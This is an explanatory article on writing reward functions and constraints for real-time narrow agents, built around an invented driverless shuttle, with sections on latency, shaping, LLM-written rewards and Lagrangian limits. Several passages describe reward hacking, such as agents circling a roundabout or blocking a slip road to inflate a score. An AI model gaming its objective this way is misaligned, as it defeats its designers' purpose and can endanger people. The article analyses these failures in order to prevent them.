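# Designing narrow objectives for AI agents that act in real time

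## What narrow objectives and real-time action mean

A narrow agent is an AI system that does one bounded task by acting in the world rather than answering open questions. Examples include driverless shuttles, aircraft collision-warning systems and programs that set prices. The designers of such a system write an objective function, a formula that scores its behaviour, and the system works to maximise or minimise that score. Many narrow agents act in a real-time environment, which changes whether or not the agent has chosen an action. Their design draws on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns behaviour from numerical scores, and on real-time computing, the study of programs whose results must arrive by a deadline.

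### A world that waits and a world that does not

A chatbot can take two seconds or two minutes to give the boiling point of ethanol, and the only difference is how long the user waits. Most agents that run on large language models can also take their time when they act, because a code file or a mathematical proof stays the same until the agent changes it. Standard reinforcement learning likewise assumes that the environment pauses while the agent selects an action, and that the agent pauses until the next observation arrives, which *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls "turn-based" interaction.

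A vehicle and the traffic around it keep moving while its computer processes a camera image, so the resulting action takes effect in a situation that differs from the one in the image. Experimenters face the same problem when they move from simulation to a physical robot. *Setting up a Reinforcement Learning Task with a Real-World Robot* (2018) explains that a simulated world stands still during the computation, whereas an agent controlling a real robot always works from delayed information. *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference* (2024) recommends a preset default action for moments when no other action is ready. The choice of default matters a good deal, since repeating the last command is very different from braking on a busy street.

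*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on three simple games that moved forward at a fixed rate, with a default action whenever the model had not finished. An agent that reasoned at length before each plan scored 0.92 out of 1 at the slowest pace and 0.05 at the fastest. An agent with a cap on its reasoning kept a steady score as the pace rose, but speed alone was not enough, because its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder.

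Training models in environments that pause for them appears to be part of the problem. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a small language model on versions of the games Frogger and Snake that paused for it, then tested it on versions that did not. Under high time pressure, it lost at least 97% of its reward. When its training included time pressure and a stream of new observations, the same model lost 18% on familiar tasks. Both groups measured time by the amount of text the model generated, and both used toy games, so the percentages do not apply to vehicles.

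### The shuttle and the basic terms

The running example is an invented driverless shuttle that carries passengers along a fixed 5 km route at up to 10 m/s (36 km/h). It chooses an action 10 times a second and brakes at 4 m/s². A full trip takes at least 500 seconds and some 5,000 decisions. At top speed, the shuttle travels 1 m between decisions and needs 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5 seconds and 10² ÷ (2 × 4) = 12.5 m to stop, not counting any delay before the brakes engage. Roughly similar vehicles exist. *On Designing Computing Systems for Autonomous Vehicles* (Yu, Tang and Liu, 2020) describes eight-seat driverless shuttles with a speed cap of 20 mph, or about 9 m/s.

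The *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. In the shuttle's case, it includes the positions and speeds of the shuttle and of nearby people and vehicles, and the colour of the traffic lights. The shuttle observes only part of the state. For example, a child behind a parked van is part of the state but does not appear in the camera image. An *action* is what the shuttle does at one decision, here a command to the steering, motor and brakes. The *policy* is the rule that maps what the shuttle observes to what it does. It can be a lookup table, a few lines of code or a large neural network.

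*Reward* is the score for a single step, and *return* is the total over a whole run. Suppose the designers award one point for each metre travelled. At top speed the agent earns one point per step, and a completed trip earns 5,000. Because other road users are unpredictable, designers usually aim for the highest average return, called the *expected return*.

Designers commonly give later rewards less weight than earlier ones by means of a *discount factor*, a number γ between 0 and 1. The return becomes

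G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. A reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its face value. This can look like a technicality, but it settles how much the future matters. Take an event 25 steps ahead, which is 2.5 seconds, the time the shuttle needs to stop from full speed. With γ = 0.99 the event keeps 78% of its weight. With γ = 0.9 it keeps 7%, and the objective then places very little value on avoiding a collision that the shuttle still has time to avoid.

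None of these definitions depends on whether the environment pauses while the agent decides. *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish et al., 2026) keeps the formula for the return unchanged in real-time tasks, but the environment advances at fixed intervals and applies whatever action the agent has submitted by then, or a fallback if there is none. An excellent action that comes a moment late can therefore lead to a lower return than a passable one that comes on time.

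### Four senses of "narrow"

People call an AI system narrow for several reasons. Its objective may score few outcomes, as when a Go program gets one point for a win and nothing else counts. It may have few actions available, like a thermostat that can only switch the heating on or off. Often people mean that it has a limited operating domain, which is the set of places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is approved to run. Level-4 vehicles, which need no human driver, are narrow in this sense because they can operate only in certain areas, as *COLA* (Liu, Wang and Zhao, 2023) notes. Finally, a system may have a short planning horizon and consider only the next few seconds.

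These properties vary independently, as four typical designs show.

| System | Outcomes scored | Actions available | Operating domain | Planning horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | Several, such as progress, collisions and comfort | Few: steer, accelerate, brake | One route, up to 10 m/s | Seconds |
| Go program | One: win or loss | Any legal move | The board | The rest of the game |
| Price-setting program | One: revenue | One: the price | Whatever the market does | Hours to months |
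| Coding agent scored by a set of tests | One: the tests pass | Any command the computer permits | Almost any software project | The whole task |

The coding agent has a very simple objective, yet it can do far more than the shuttle can. Restricting a system to a few actions limits what it can do to the world, but scoring it on only a few outcomes does not, and it leaves more of the world out of the score. Anyone who says a system is safe because it is narrow should therefore say which kind of narrowness they mean.

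Narrowness can also cause harm. If the shuttle plans only one second ahead, at top speed it considers 10 m of road, less than the 12.5 m it needs to stop. The short horizon keeps the computation small, but it means the shuttle considers some collisions only when it is too late to avoid them.

### Deadlines and latency

*Latency* is the time from an observation to the effect of the action based on it, while the *time step* is the fixed interval between one decision and the next. In the shuttles that Yu and colleagues built, sensing, perception and planning run in sequence, but the computer starts on new sensor data before it has finished with the old. A vehicle that works this way can issue a command every 100 milliseconds (ms) even though each command is based on an image 200 ms old, so a short time step does not guarantee low latency.

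Engineers sort deadlines by what a late result is worth. *Scheduling Data-Intensive Workloads in Large-Scale Distributed Systems* (2025) gives the usual definitions:

- With a **soft** deadline, a late result keeps some value, which shrinks as time passes. A program that responds slowly to a user's click is annoying but still useful.
- With a **firm** deadline, a late result is worthless but does no great damage. A video player discards a frame that arrives after its successor.
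- With a **hard** deadline, a late result is worthless and the lateness itself may be catastrophic. The example is a system that monitors patients, where a delayed analysis can cost lives.

Whether driving imposes a hard deadline is debatable. In *Isolation-aware Scheduling Framework*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) require the chain from sensor to control command to finish within 100 ms, but they treat this limit much like a firm deadline and accept a small probability of missing it. They argue that the driving software is not the last line of defence, because a separate function can bring the vehicle to a controlled stop. They add that a limited hardware budget is better used for redundant software to handle rare situations than for enough capacity to rule out every timeout. This is reasonable, but it only moves the hard deadline to the backup, which must still notice the failure and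 stop the vehicle in time. Stopping in the vehicle's own path must also be safe.

An occasional missed deadline is often harmless. *Real-Time scheduling* (2015) describes what happens when a controller finishes late. The motor or valve reuses the previous command, and in many systems the only result is somewhat worse performance. Persistent delay can do more harm. In an experiment in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026), driving models with up to 100 ms of added delay completed at least 91% of their routes. With 200 ms, they completed at most 8% and collided on at least 83%. Most of the decline set in at around 150 ms, so a designer cannot assume that a small increase in delay will reduce safety only slightly.

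For the same reason, average latency is a poor measure of safety. Liu and colleagues measured Apollo, a widely used driving platform from the Chinese company Baidu, and found an average latency of 73.73 ms and a worst case of 203.16 ms. At 10 m/s, the shuttle would travel 0.7 m during the average delay and 2 m during the longest one. Apollo's latency rose with the density of traffic because the software had more objects to process, so the vehicle tended to react most slowly when the road was most crowded. An average taken over a day of mostly empty streets would hide this. A measured maximum is only the longest delay anyone has recorded, and a guarantee needs an upper bound on how long the program can ever take.

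The shuttle's effective deadline changes from moment to moment with its speed, its distance from other road users and what it can see. Liu and colleagues also delayed a vehicle's commands by increasing amounts until it crashed. At 35 km/h, close to the shuttle's top speed, a vehicle 10 m behind another that braked suddenly avoided a crash with delays of up to about 411 ms. At 25 km/h, with a hidden road user cutting in 3.9 m ahead, the limit was only about 160 ms.

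### When the written objective is wrong

*Misspecification* is a difference between the objective as written and what the designers want. One point per metre is a misspecified objective for the shuttle because it leaves out the passengers' comfort and the safety of people in the road. Nearly every objective is somewhat misspecified, since a formula short enough to write down omits things people care about. This may do no harm for a long time if the omitted things happen to turn out well.

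*Reward hacking* occurs when a system scores well on the written objective in a way that defeats the objective's purpose, as the shuttle would if it collected its metres by circling a car park. A system can do this without malice or any understanding of what the designers meant. It only has to find behaviour that scores highly under the formula, which is the only statement of the purpose it has. Reward hacking is one way that misspecification, a fault in the objective, shows up in behaviour.

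The shuttle's designer has to decide together what to score and how soon the shuttle should act. An objective with more terms or a longer time horizon may come closer to what people want, but it usually takes longer to compute, and the shuttle moves a metre every tenth of a second. A faster computation leaves less time to examine consequences, and is no use if the score favours the wrong behaviour.

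## Turning a task into a reward function

The shuttle's passengers want to arrive unhurt and in reasonable comfort, and people who live along the route want to cross the road safely. A learning program needs a number at every step, so the designers have to turn these wishes into a formula. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) note that the standard reinforcement learning textbook has four paragraphs on how to do this when no measure of success already exists. They endorse the textbook's main advice to score outcomes and let the agent work out how to achieve them.

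### Listing and measuring the outcomes

The designers first list everything that makes one trip better than another. For driving, Knox and colleagues suggest progress towards the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on people outside. Anything the designers leave out has a weight of zero, as comfort does when the shuttle earns one point per metre. They must also decide whose interests count, since the operator, the passengers and a cyclist on the route want different things.

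These outcomes, even progress, are hard to measure. One natural measure of progress is the share of the route completed at each step, which adds up to 1 over a full trip. Suppose one shuttle always stops halfway, while another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both average 0.5, but most passengers would rather risk a cancelled trip than always be left 2.5 km from their stop. Counting only completed trips fixes this, but it treats a passenger dropped off 50 m short the same as one who never left.

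Legal penalties are hard to turn into a reward function because they come as fines, lost time and occasionally prison, with no obvious way to convert between them, and they leave out the harm to everyone else. Comfort is also hard to measure. A survey after each ride would annoy passengers, and their answers may be biased. A formula based on acceleration would miss the fear passengers feel when a driver brakes later than they would, even if the car was never in danger. Knox and colleagues suggest that whether passengers use the service again might be a better measure.

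### Putting the outcomes in one unit

The agent maximises a single number, so the designers have to combine metres, minutes and injuries. Most use a weighted sum such as

reward = w₁ × progress − w₂ × collision − w₃ × discomfort

where each weight w sets how much of one outcome is worth how much of another. A sum of this kind always lets enough progress make up for a collision. Designers who do not want that trade at any price can use a constraint instead.

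Designers usually find the weights by trial and error. They train an agent, watch it drive, adjust the weights and train again. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had worked this way. The resulting weights suit the learning program and the length of the trial runs used to choose them. Designers often train the final agent for longer, which gives it time to find behaviour that nobody saw in the trial runs.

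Knox and colleagues propose money as a common unit, because prices can replace arbitrary weights. Some prices already exist, such as the $11.6 million that the US Department of Transportation assigned to a "statistical life" in 2020, which government agencies use to price small reductions in the risk of death. Money makes the trade-offs easier to inspect but doesn't settle them. Richer people can pay more to avoid the same injury, so someone still has to choose whose prices to use.

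### Rewarding progress without rewarding circles

An untrained agent may never finish a trip, so if the only reward comes at the end, it has almost nothing to learn from. Designers therefore use *reward shaping*, which gives the agent extra points for behaviour that usually helps, such as staying near the centre of the lane. These incentives can easily become goals in their own right. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

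A well-known flaw of progress bonuses is that an agent can collect them repeatedly without finishing the task. Suppose the shuttle earns one point for each metre it moves closer to the terminus and loses nothing when it moves away. If the route includes a roundabout 40 m across, each lap takes the shuttle 40 m closer and then 40 m farther away, for a gain of 40 points. After 125 laps, it has earned 5,000 points, as many as for a completed trip, without leaving the roundabout.

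Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced bugs of this kind to the form of the bonus and found a form that avoids them. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which says roughly how promising that state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Let the shuttle's potential be minus its distance from the terminus in metres, and ignore discounting for the moment (γ = 1). The shuttle now gains a point for each metre closer and loses one for each metre farther away, so a lap of the roundabout earns 40 − 40 = 0.

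To see why this leaves the best policy unchanged, add up the shaping rewards over a run of T steps, discounting each one as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If the potential is zero wherever a run ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends only on where the run started, so it changes every policy's return by the same amount, and the same policy still has the highest return.

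The condition that the potential must be zero when a run ends is easy to overlook. A shuttle that crashes halfway has collected 2,500 shaping points. Because the crash ends the run, the potential rises from −2,500 to 0 and the last step adds another 2,500 points. This brings the total to 5,000, the same as for every other run, and leaves the separate penalty to discourage crashing, even though awarding points at the moment of impact looks absurd. Without those last points, the crashed shuttle would end with 2,500 more shaping points than one that never left the depot.

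Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other kind of addition, apart from rescaling the whole reward, can change the best policy in some environments. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later extended their result by identifying all the changes that preserve the best policies of a given task. These theorems concern the best possible policy, but a poor choice of potential can still slow learning, and the agent may then finish training with a policy far from the best.

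### Eight checks, and what they found

Knox and colleagues drew up eight checks for reward functions, most of which a designer can apply before any training. A reward function that fails any of the first four has a fault, while failing one of the last four is a warning.

| Check | What goes wrong | Example for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward includes hints that may change the best policy | Points for keeping to the centre of the lane |
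| Preference order | The run that people agree is worse gets the higher score | A crash halfway outscores staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | Driving outscores parking at a crash rate that people would reject | Driving still wins at one crash in 11 trips |
| Learnable loophole | The reward encourages bad behaviour that appears in training | Laps of the roundabout |
| Missing outcome | Something people care about has no term | Violent braking costs nothing |
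| Redundant outcome | Two terms count the same thing | A collision penalty and a repair bill both charge for one dented bumper |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer adjusts the reward until the agent performs well | Weights chosen after short training runs |
| Incomplete description | The write-up omits the reward, discount factor, time step or conditions for ending a run | Nobody records whether a crash ends the trip |

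They then applied the checks to 19 research papers on reinforcement learning for driving. Thirteen clearly used shaping and two more arguably did. The hints included points for overtaking and for steering straight at all times. They examined ten of the papers closely, usually by writing to their authors. Eight of the ten used shaping, but none of those eight separated the hints from the real objective or discussed whether they could change the best policy. Only one of the ten fully described the reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a run.

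The check on preference order compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. Nine of the ten papers gave enough information to calculate both scores, and the crash scored higher in seven of them. The unrewarded ending described above shows how this can happen. With one point per metre and a penalty of 1,000 for a crash, the shuttle scores 1,500 for crashing halfway and 0 for staying at the depot. Knox and colleagues calculated the scores without discounting, but nearly all the papers used discounting in training, so the agents in those papers did not learn from exactly these totals. The papers also describe research prototypes rather than vehicles in service.

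### How bad must a crash be?

A reward function can rank a crash below a parked car and still accept far too many crashes. To measure this, Knox and colleagues calculate an *indifference point*, the success rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected score. If p is the probability that a trip succeeds and G is the score of a whole run, the indifference point satisfies

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

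Suppose the shuttle scores +10 for a completed trip, 0 for staying parked and −100 for a trip that ends in a crash halfway. If p is the probability of completing a trip, driving scores the same on average as staying parked when 10p − 100(1 − p) = 0. This gives p = 10/11, or ten completed trips for every crash. Ten trips cover 50 km and the failed one covers 2.5 km, so the shuttle breaks even at one crash per 52.5 km. Even though the penalty is ten times the reward, a shuttle that made 11 trips a day and crashed on one of them would score as well as one that never left the depot.

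The calculation also works backwards. If the operator will accept no more than one crash per million kilometres, the shuttle must complete about 200,000 trips per crash, and the crash score must be about −2 million. In money, if a completed trip is worth $10, a crash has to cost $2 million. At the Transportation Department's 2020 figure for the value of a statistical life, that corresponds to about a one-in-six chance of killing someone. If the average crash actually costs $200,000, the shuttle breaks even at one crash per 100,000 km. An operator who finds that rate unacceptable has either left something out of the cost or doesn't believe the decision should be based on money.

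Even under the strictest reward function in the nine driving papers, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American and still be acceptable. Knox and colleagues roughly estimated the teenager's crash rate by multiplying the rate for that age group by 37. One of the nine papers also concerned a racing video game, in which crashes hurt nobody. The gap is so large that neither point makes much difference to the result.

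Even when the penalty for crashing is small, an agent scores higher by avoiding a crash if doing so doesn't lower the rest of its score. The size of the penalty matters when safety conflicts with another goal, for example when a shuttle could save a minute by passing closer to pedestrians.

Researchers keep the crash penalty low because an agent crashes constantly early in training, and with a heavy penalty it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that designers can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raise the penalty gradually during training. The final objective stays intact because the penalty eventually reaches its true value.

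Even so, an agent has difficulty learning from a huge penalty for a very rare event. At the target rate, the shuttle would drive nonstop for more than three years between crashes, so an agent would need a very large number of runs to distinguish one crash per million kilometres from two.

### The reward of a champion racing agent

Hand-written rewards can work very well. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes Gran Turismo Sophy, an agent that beat four of the world's best players of a realistic PlayStation racing game.

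Sophy earned reward for progress along the track and lost it for leaving the course, hitting a wall or losing grip. These terms gave it feedback almost continuously, whereas a reward for winning would have arrived only at the end of each race. Progress is much safer to reward on a racetrack than on a street, because a racing car is meant to lap the track and the car that makes progress fastest wins.

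Racing against other cars required more reward terms. Sophy gained reward for overtaking and lost it when an opponent overtook, so two cars gained nothing by repeatedly swapping places. The roundabout loophole disappears for the same reason if the agent loses as much reward for moving away from the terminus as it gains for moving closer.

Fair driving was harder to score because the rules of racing etiquette are loose and human stewards enforce them. Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* explains that the agent could detect contact with another car but could not tell who was to blame or whether the contact deserved a penalty. The designers therefore approximated the stewards' judgement with separate penalties for any collision, for running into the car in front, and for contact that a simple rule classed as unsporting.

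A contact penalty used as a substitute for judging fair driving can be too strict or too lenient. If it applies to every contact, it also penalises the agent when another car hits it, which can make the agent too timid to race. If it applies only to contact that breaks a simple rule, the agent can cause any other contact without penalty. Sony AI adds that the agent's behaviour also depended on its skill and the opponents it trained against, so the reward function alone did not determine how fairly it drove.

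### Rewards written by language models

Several research groups now use large language models to write reward functions as code. The best-known system is Nvidia's Eureka. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) describes how it works. The language model reads a simulator's source code and proposes a batch of reward functions. Eureka trains an agent on each one and keeps the best. It then gives the model a summary of how each reward term behaved during training, and the model writes the next batch. Eureka's rewards outperformed those of human experts on most of its test tasks.

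However, Eureka needs a human-written measure of success, such as a robot's average speed, to decide which agent is best. It automates the search for useful hints but not the decision about what counts as a good result. That decision is easy for a running robot, but it takes most of the effort when designing a reward for a shuttle.

Cardenoso and Caarls built a system called LEARN-Opt in which the language model also writes the measure of success. They ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times each on five simulated robot tasks. Each run trained up to 40 candidate reward functions and produced a final one. On average, both systems' reward functions did worse than the simulator's default on all five tasks. A four-legged robot, for example, reached an average speed of 7.04 with the default, 5.55 with Eureka's reward functions and 5.30 with LEARN-Opt's. The best of each system's ten runs beat the default,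 at 7.82 for Eureka and 8.07 for LEARN-Opt. A user who wants a good reward function therefore needs many attempts and a reliable way to choose among them. The researchers picked the best runs using measures they had written themselves.

*RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a newer system, arranges attempts at a reward function in a tree so that the language model can return to earlier ones and combine their strongest parts. The researchers report better results than earlier systems on 17 simulated control tasks, but they too supply the measure of success.

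In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 write shaping rewards for small grid worlds in which an agent has to find keys, open doors and reach a goal. In one version, the model wrote the reward once, and in another, it revised the reward up to three times after short training runs, with warnings about common mistakes. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the trained agent completed the task.

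| Task | No shaping | Written once | Revised | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a key, open a door, reach a goal | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| Search a corridor of rooms for a key | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| Cross a gap in a field of lava | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| Find a goal in four rooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

On the lava and four-room tasks, the agent did better with no shaping. One reward function for the key-and-door task gave the agent 0.02 points for every step forward, so it learned to walk in circles collecting points and completed the task only about 5% of the time. This is the roundabout problem again, and it happened for the same reason, because the program did not require the model's hints to take the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

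The gains from revision are less certain than they appear in the table. The revised version had more advice in its instructions and up to 50% more training. When Wang and colleagues gave both versions the same advice and tested three language models on two tasks, none of the six differences was statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Having the model write several reward functions and keeping the best one was also competitive with revision. In a small test on the corridor task, switching off the automatic warning about reward hacking raised the success rate from 71% to 100%, apparently because the warning had prompted the model to change rewards that were already working.

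A more detailed description of the goal does not necessarily help either. In September 2026, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, asked the language model Gemini 3 to write rewards for simulations of pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and highway traffic. They ranked the same 500 runs by each generated reward and by a known "true" reward, then scored how well the rankings matched, with 1 meaning identical rankings and 0 meaning no relation. When the goal in the traffic task was to maximise average speed, a very detailed description produced a score of 1.00. When the goal was to balance speed against safe distances between vehicles, an equally detailed description produced 0.17. The model wrote an accurate reward for a single outcome but was much less accurate when the reward had to weigh two outcomes against each other.

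Their alternative, called EARS, separates these jobs. One language model plays a person with a stake in the task and another plays a facilitator, and together they choose a short list of measurable outcomes. The program then generates pairs of imaginary runs that differ in at most two outcomes, has a respondent choose the better run in each pair, and calculates weights that fit the choices. When the respondent was a language model working from a realistic written description, the score on one version of the insulin task rose from 0.27 to 0.85, but the score on the traffic task with two goals fell from 0.27 to about zero. No human made any of the choices, so the study does not show whether people can choose sensibly between imaginary runs, some of which may be physically impossible.

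### Repairing a reward with feedback

People can often tell that a run is bad even when they cannot write a formula that says so. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use such judgements to correct a reward function that already exists. Their method starts with the designer's reward and adds a learned correction g:

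repaired reward = written reward + g

The program trains an agent on the current reward and pairs its runs with those of a reference policy, which may be mediocre. A judge says which run in each pair is better, and the program adjusts g to fit those judgments. It assumes the judge prefers run A to run B with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is A's return minus B's. This probability is 50% when the returns are equal and 88% when A's is 2 points higher.

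Many corrections would fit the same answers, so the method adds two rules. First, g should stay close to zero for pairs that the written reward already ranks correctly. Second, if the written reward ranks a pair wrongly, g should lower the score of the worse run rather than raise that of the better one. The second rule suits reward hacking, where the written reward usually gives too many points for something undesirable. If the shuttle kept circling the roundabout, a few comparisons with a slow but complete trip should teach the program to subtract points for the extra laps and leave the rest of the reward alone.

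The researchers tested the method on the pandemic, insulin and traffic simulations and a toy gardening task, all with reward functions known to cause trouble. In the traffic simulation, the written reward was the average speed of all vehicles, and the automated cars raised it by blocking a slip road so that slower traffic could not join the highway. By the end of the tests, the repair method outperformed the reference policy in all four environments. It also matched or beat every alternative in each, including methods that learn a reward from scratch, and usually needed far fewer comparisons.

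These results come from three training runs per method, and the judge was a program that knew the true reward and made only occasional random errors. Human judges may tire, disagree or fail to notice what went wrong in a long run. In the insulin simulation, performance eventually fell when the agent trained on the repaired reward for longer than it had during the repairs. The method also depends on the fault appearing in the runs the judge sees. A few dozen comparisons would probably expose a shuttle that drives in circles, but would be very unlikely to include a crash that happens once in 200,000 trips.

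## Using limits and caps instead of penalties

An agent will accept a penalty in its reward function whenever doing so raises its total score. Suppose the shuttle earns 2 points for every second it saves and loses 5 for every hard-braking event. If it approaches a junction at full speed and brakes late, it saves 3 seconds, earning 6 points and losing 5, so it learns to brake hard at every junction. A penalty of 7 would stop this, but if the operator later raised the reward to 3 points per second, the shuttle would brake hard again. Even the crash score of −2 million from the previous section makes one crash per million kilometres acceptable.

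Designers may want to rule out some of these trades. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei give the example of robots that work with people and should never injure anyone while learning. They propose that researchers on safe learning adopt constrained reinforcement learning as the standard approach. The designer sets a limit separately from the reward, so nobody has to decide how many seconds a hard stop is worth.

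### Writing the limit down

The usual model is the *constrained Markov decision process*. It gives every step two scores, a reward r and a cost c. For the shuttle, c could be 1 when it brakes hard and 0 otherwise. The agent's task is to

maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

where E stands for "expected", as in expected return, and d is the limit. No amount of progress makes up for an average cost above d. Once the cost is below d, the agent gains nothing by reducing it further.

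The discount factor can weaken the limit without anyone noticing. With γ = 0.99 and ten decisions a second, a hard-braking event one minute into the trip counts only 0.2% as much as one at the start. A limit calculated from the start of the trip would then barely count anything after the first minute. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated safety tests, defines the limit so that it must hold from every state the agent might be in, and judges trained agents by the undiscounted cost of a whole run. The examples below also count every event equally.

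### Letting the limit set the price

Most learning programs can only maximise a single number. The *Lagrangian method* therefore turns the limit back into a penalty, but adjusts the size of the penalty during training. The agent maximises

return − λ × (cost − d)

where λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*, is the current price of one unit of cost. After each round of training, the program measures the average cost and updates the price:

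λ ← max(0, λ + η(cost − d))

The penalty weight rises when the agent exceeds the limit and falls when the agent is below it. The step size η sets how fast the weight changes, and taking the maximum with zero keeps the weight from going negative, which would reward the agent for the behavior being limited.

Suppose the shuttle's route has four junctions, the limit is one hard-braking event per trip, and η is 0.5. Braking late still gains 6 points. When λ is 5.8, the agent brakes hard at all four junctions, so λ rises to 5.8 + 0.5 × (4 − 1) = 7.3. The agent then stops braking hard, and λ falls by 0.5 a round, through 6.8 and 6.3 to 5.8, where the agent again brakes hard at all four junctions. The average over this four-round cycle is one event per trip, but each policy in it produces either four events or none. If training stops in the round when λ is 5.8, the shuttle goes into service braking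 hard four times per trip.

The right penalty is 6, at which the agent gains nothing from braking late and can do it once per trip. In theory, training with the right penalty solves the original problem, but that penalty is hard to find, and real agents take time to respond when it changes. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) traced the swings to the update rule, which responds only to the accumulated excess. The paper's version also responds to the current excess and how fast it is changing, as a good thermostat reduces the heat before the room gets too hot.

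### How often trained agents break their limits

*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) compared the two update rules on eight simulated tasks, with two limits per task and ten training runs per setting. The average cost near the end of training was above the limit in 4 of 16 settings with the standard rule and in 7 of 16 with a version of Stooke's rule that left out the rate of change. In eight of these 11 cases the cost exceeded the limit by less than 20%, but in the worst case it was 27.5 against a limit of 10. Individual runs varied widely, so a method that meets the limit on average can still produce an agent that breaks it. Because Lagrangian methods do not strictly enforce limits, Spoor and colleagues ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than the one they need.

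Tomilin and colleagues tested eight methods on eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. They called a method safe on a task if its average cost was below 25 per run. The last column counts the tasks on which each method earned the most reward among the safe methods.

| Method | Safe, out of 24 | Best safe reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the cost | 3 | 2 |
| Fixed penalty | 12 | 1 |
| Lagrangian | 23 | 2 |
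| Lagrangian with Stooke's update | 19 | 1 |
| Penalty that grows while the agent exceeds the limit (P3O) | 17 | 8 |
| Small policy changes that keep the expected cost within bounds (FOCOPS) | 20 | 6 |
| Alternate between raising reward and cutting cost (CRPO) | 14 | 3 |
| Show the agent its remaining cost budget (Sauté) | 6 | 1 |

The fixed penalty was safe on seven of the eight easiest tasks but on only two of the eight hardest, so a penalty that is large enough in one setting may be far too small in another. The Lagrangian method was almost always safe but usually too cautious to earn much reward. The standard for "safe" is also lenient, because an agent can incur 24 units of cost on every run and still meet it.

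*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026), a study of a legged robot for work on the Moon, separates hard limits from soft ones. The trained robot broke no hard limit in 5,000 test runs on simple terrain. It exceeded its soft limit on body speed 11.6% of the time and its limit on joint position 6.5% of the time. When trained without soft limits, it exceeded the joint position limit 38.6% of the time, so the soft limits changed its behaviour.

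Zero violations in 5,000 runs is a good result, but it does not show that violations are rare enough for a vehicle. If the shuttle completed 5,000 trips without a crash, its true crash rate could be as high as about one in 1,700 trips, at 95% confidence, which is well above the previous section's target of one in 200,000.

### What an average limit permits

A shuttle that brakes hard ten times on one trip and not at all on the next nine meets an average limit of one hard-braking event per trip, but the nine smooth trips don't help the passengers on the rough one. If hard braking saves more time on some trips than on others, the agent scores best by using its whole allowance on the trips where it saves the most.

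*Saute RL* (2022) shows the same pattern in a simulated car that drives past hazards to a goal. The table gives the safety cost per run during training. The last two columns give the costs that 90% and 99% of runs did not exceed.

| Method | Average | 90% of runs | 99% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| Lagrangian limit on the average | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| Stooke's version | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
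| Limit on the worst runs | 1.0 | 0 | 39 |
| Limit on every run (Sauté) | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Stooke's version had a lower average than training with no limit, but its worst 1% of runs were worse, which a designer who looked only at the average would have missed.

One alternative is to limit the probability of a bad run, for example by allowing more than two hard-braking events on at most 1% of trips. Such a limit ignores how bad those trips are, so a trip with 50 events counts the same as one with three. The limit's effect also depends on whether the probability is per trip or per time step. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) limits the share of time steps on which a two-legged robot called Bolt violates a constraint. If the shuttle could break a rule on 0.1% of its steps, it could do so five times on every 5,000-step trip.

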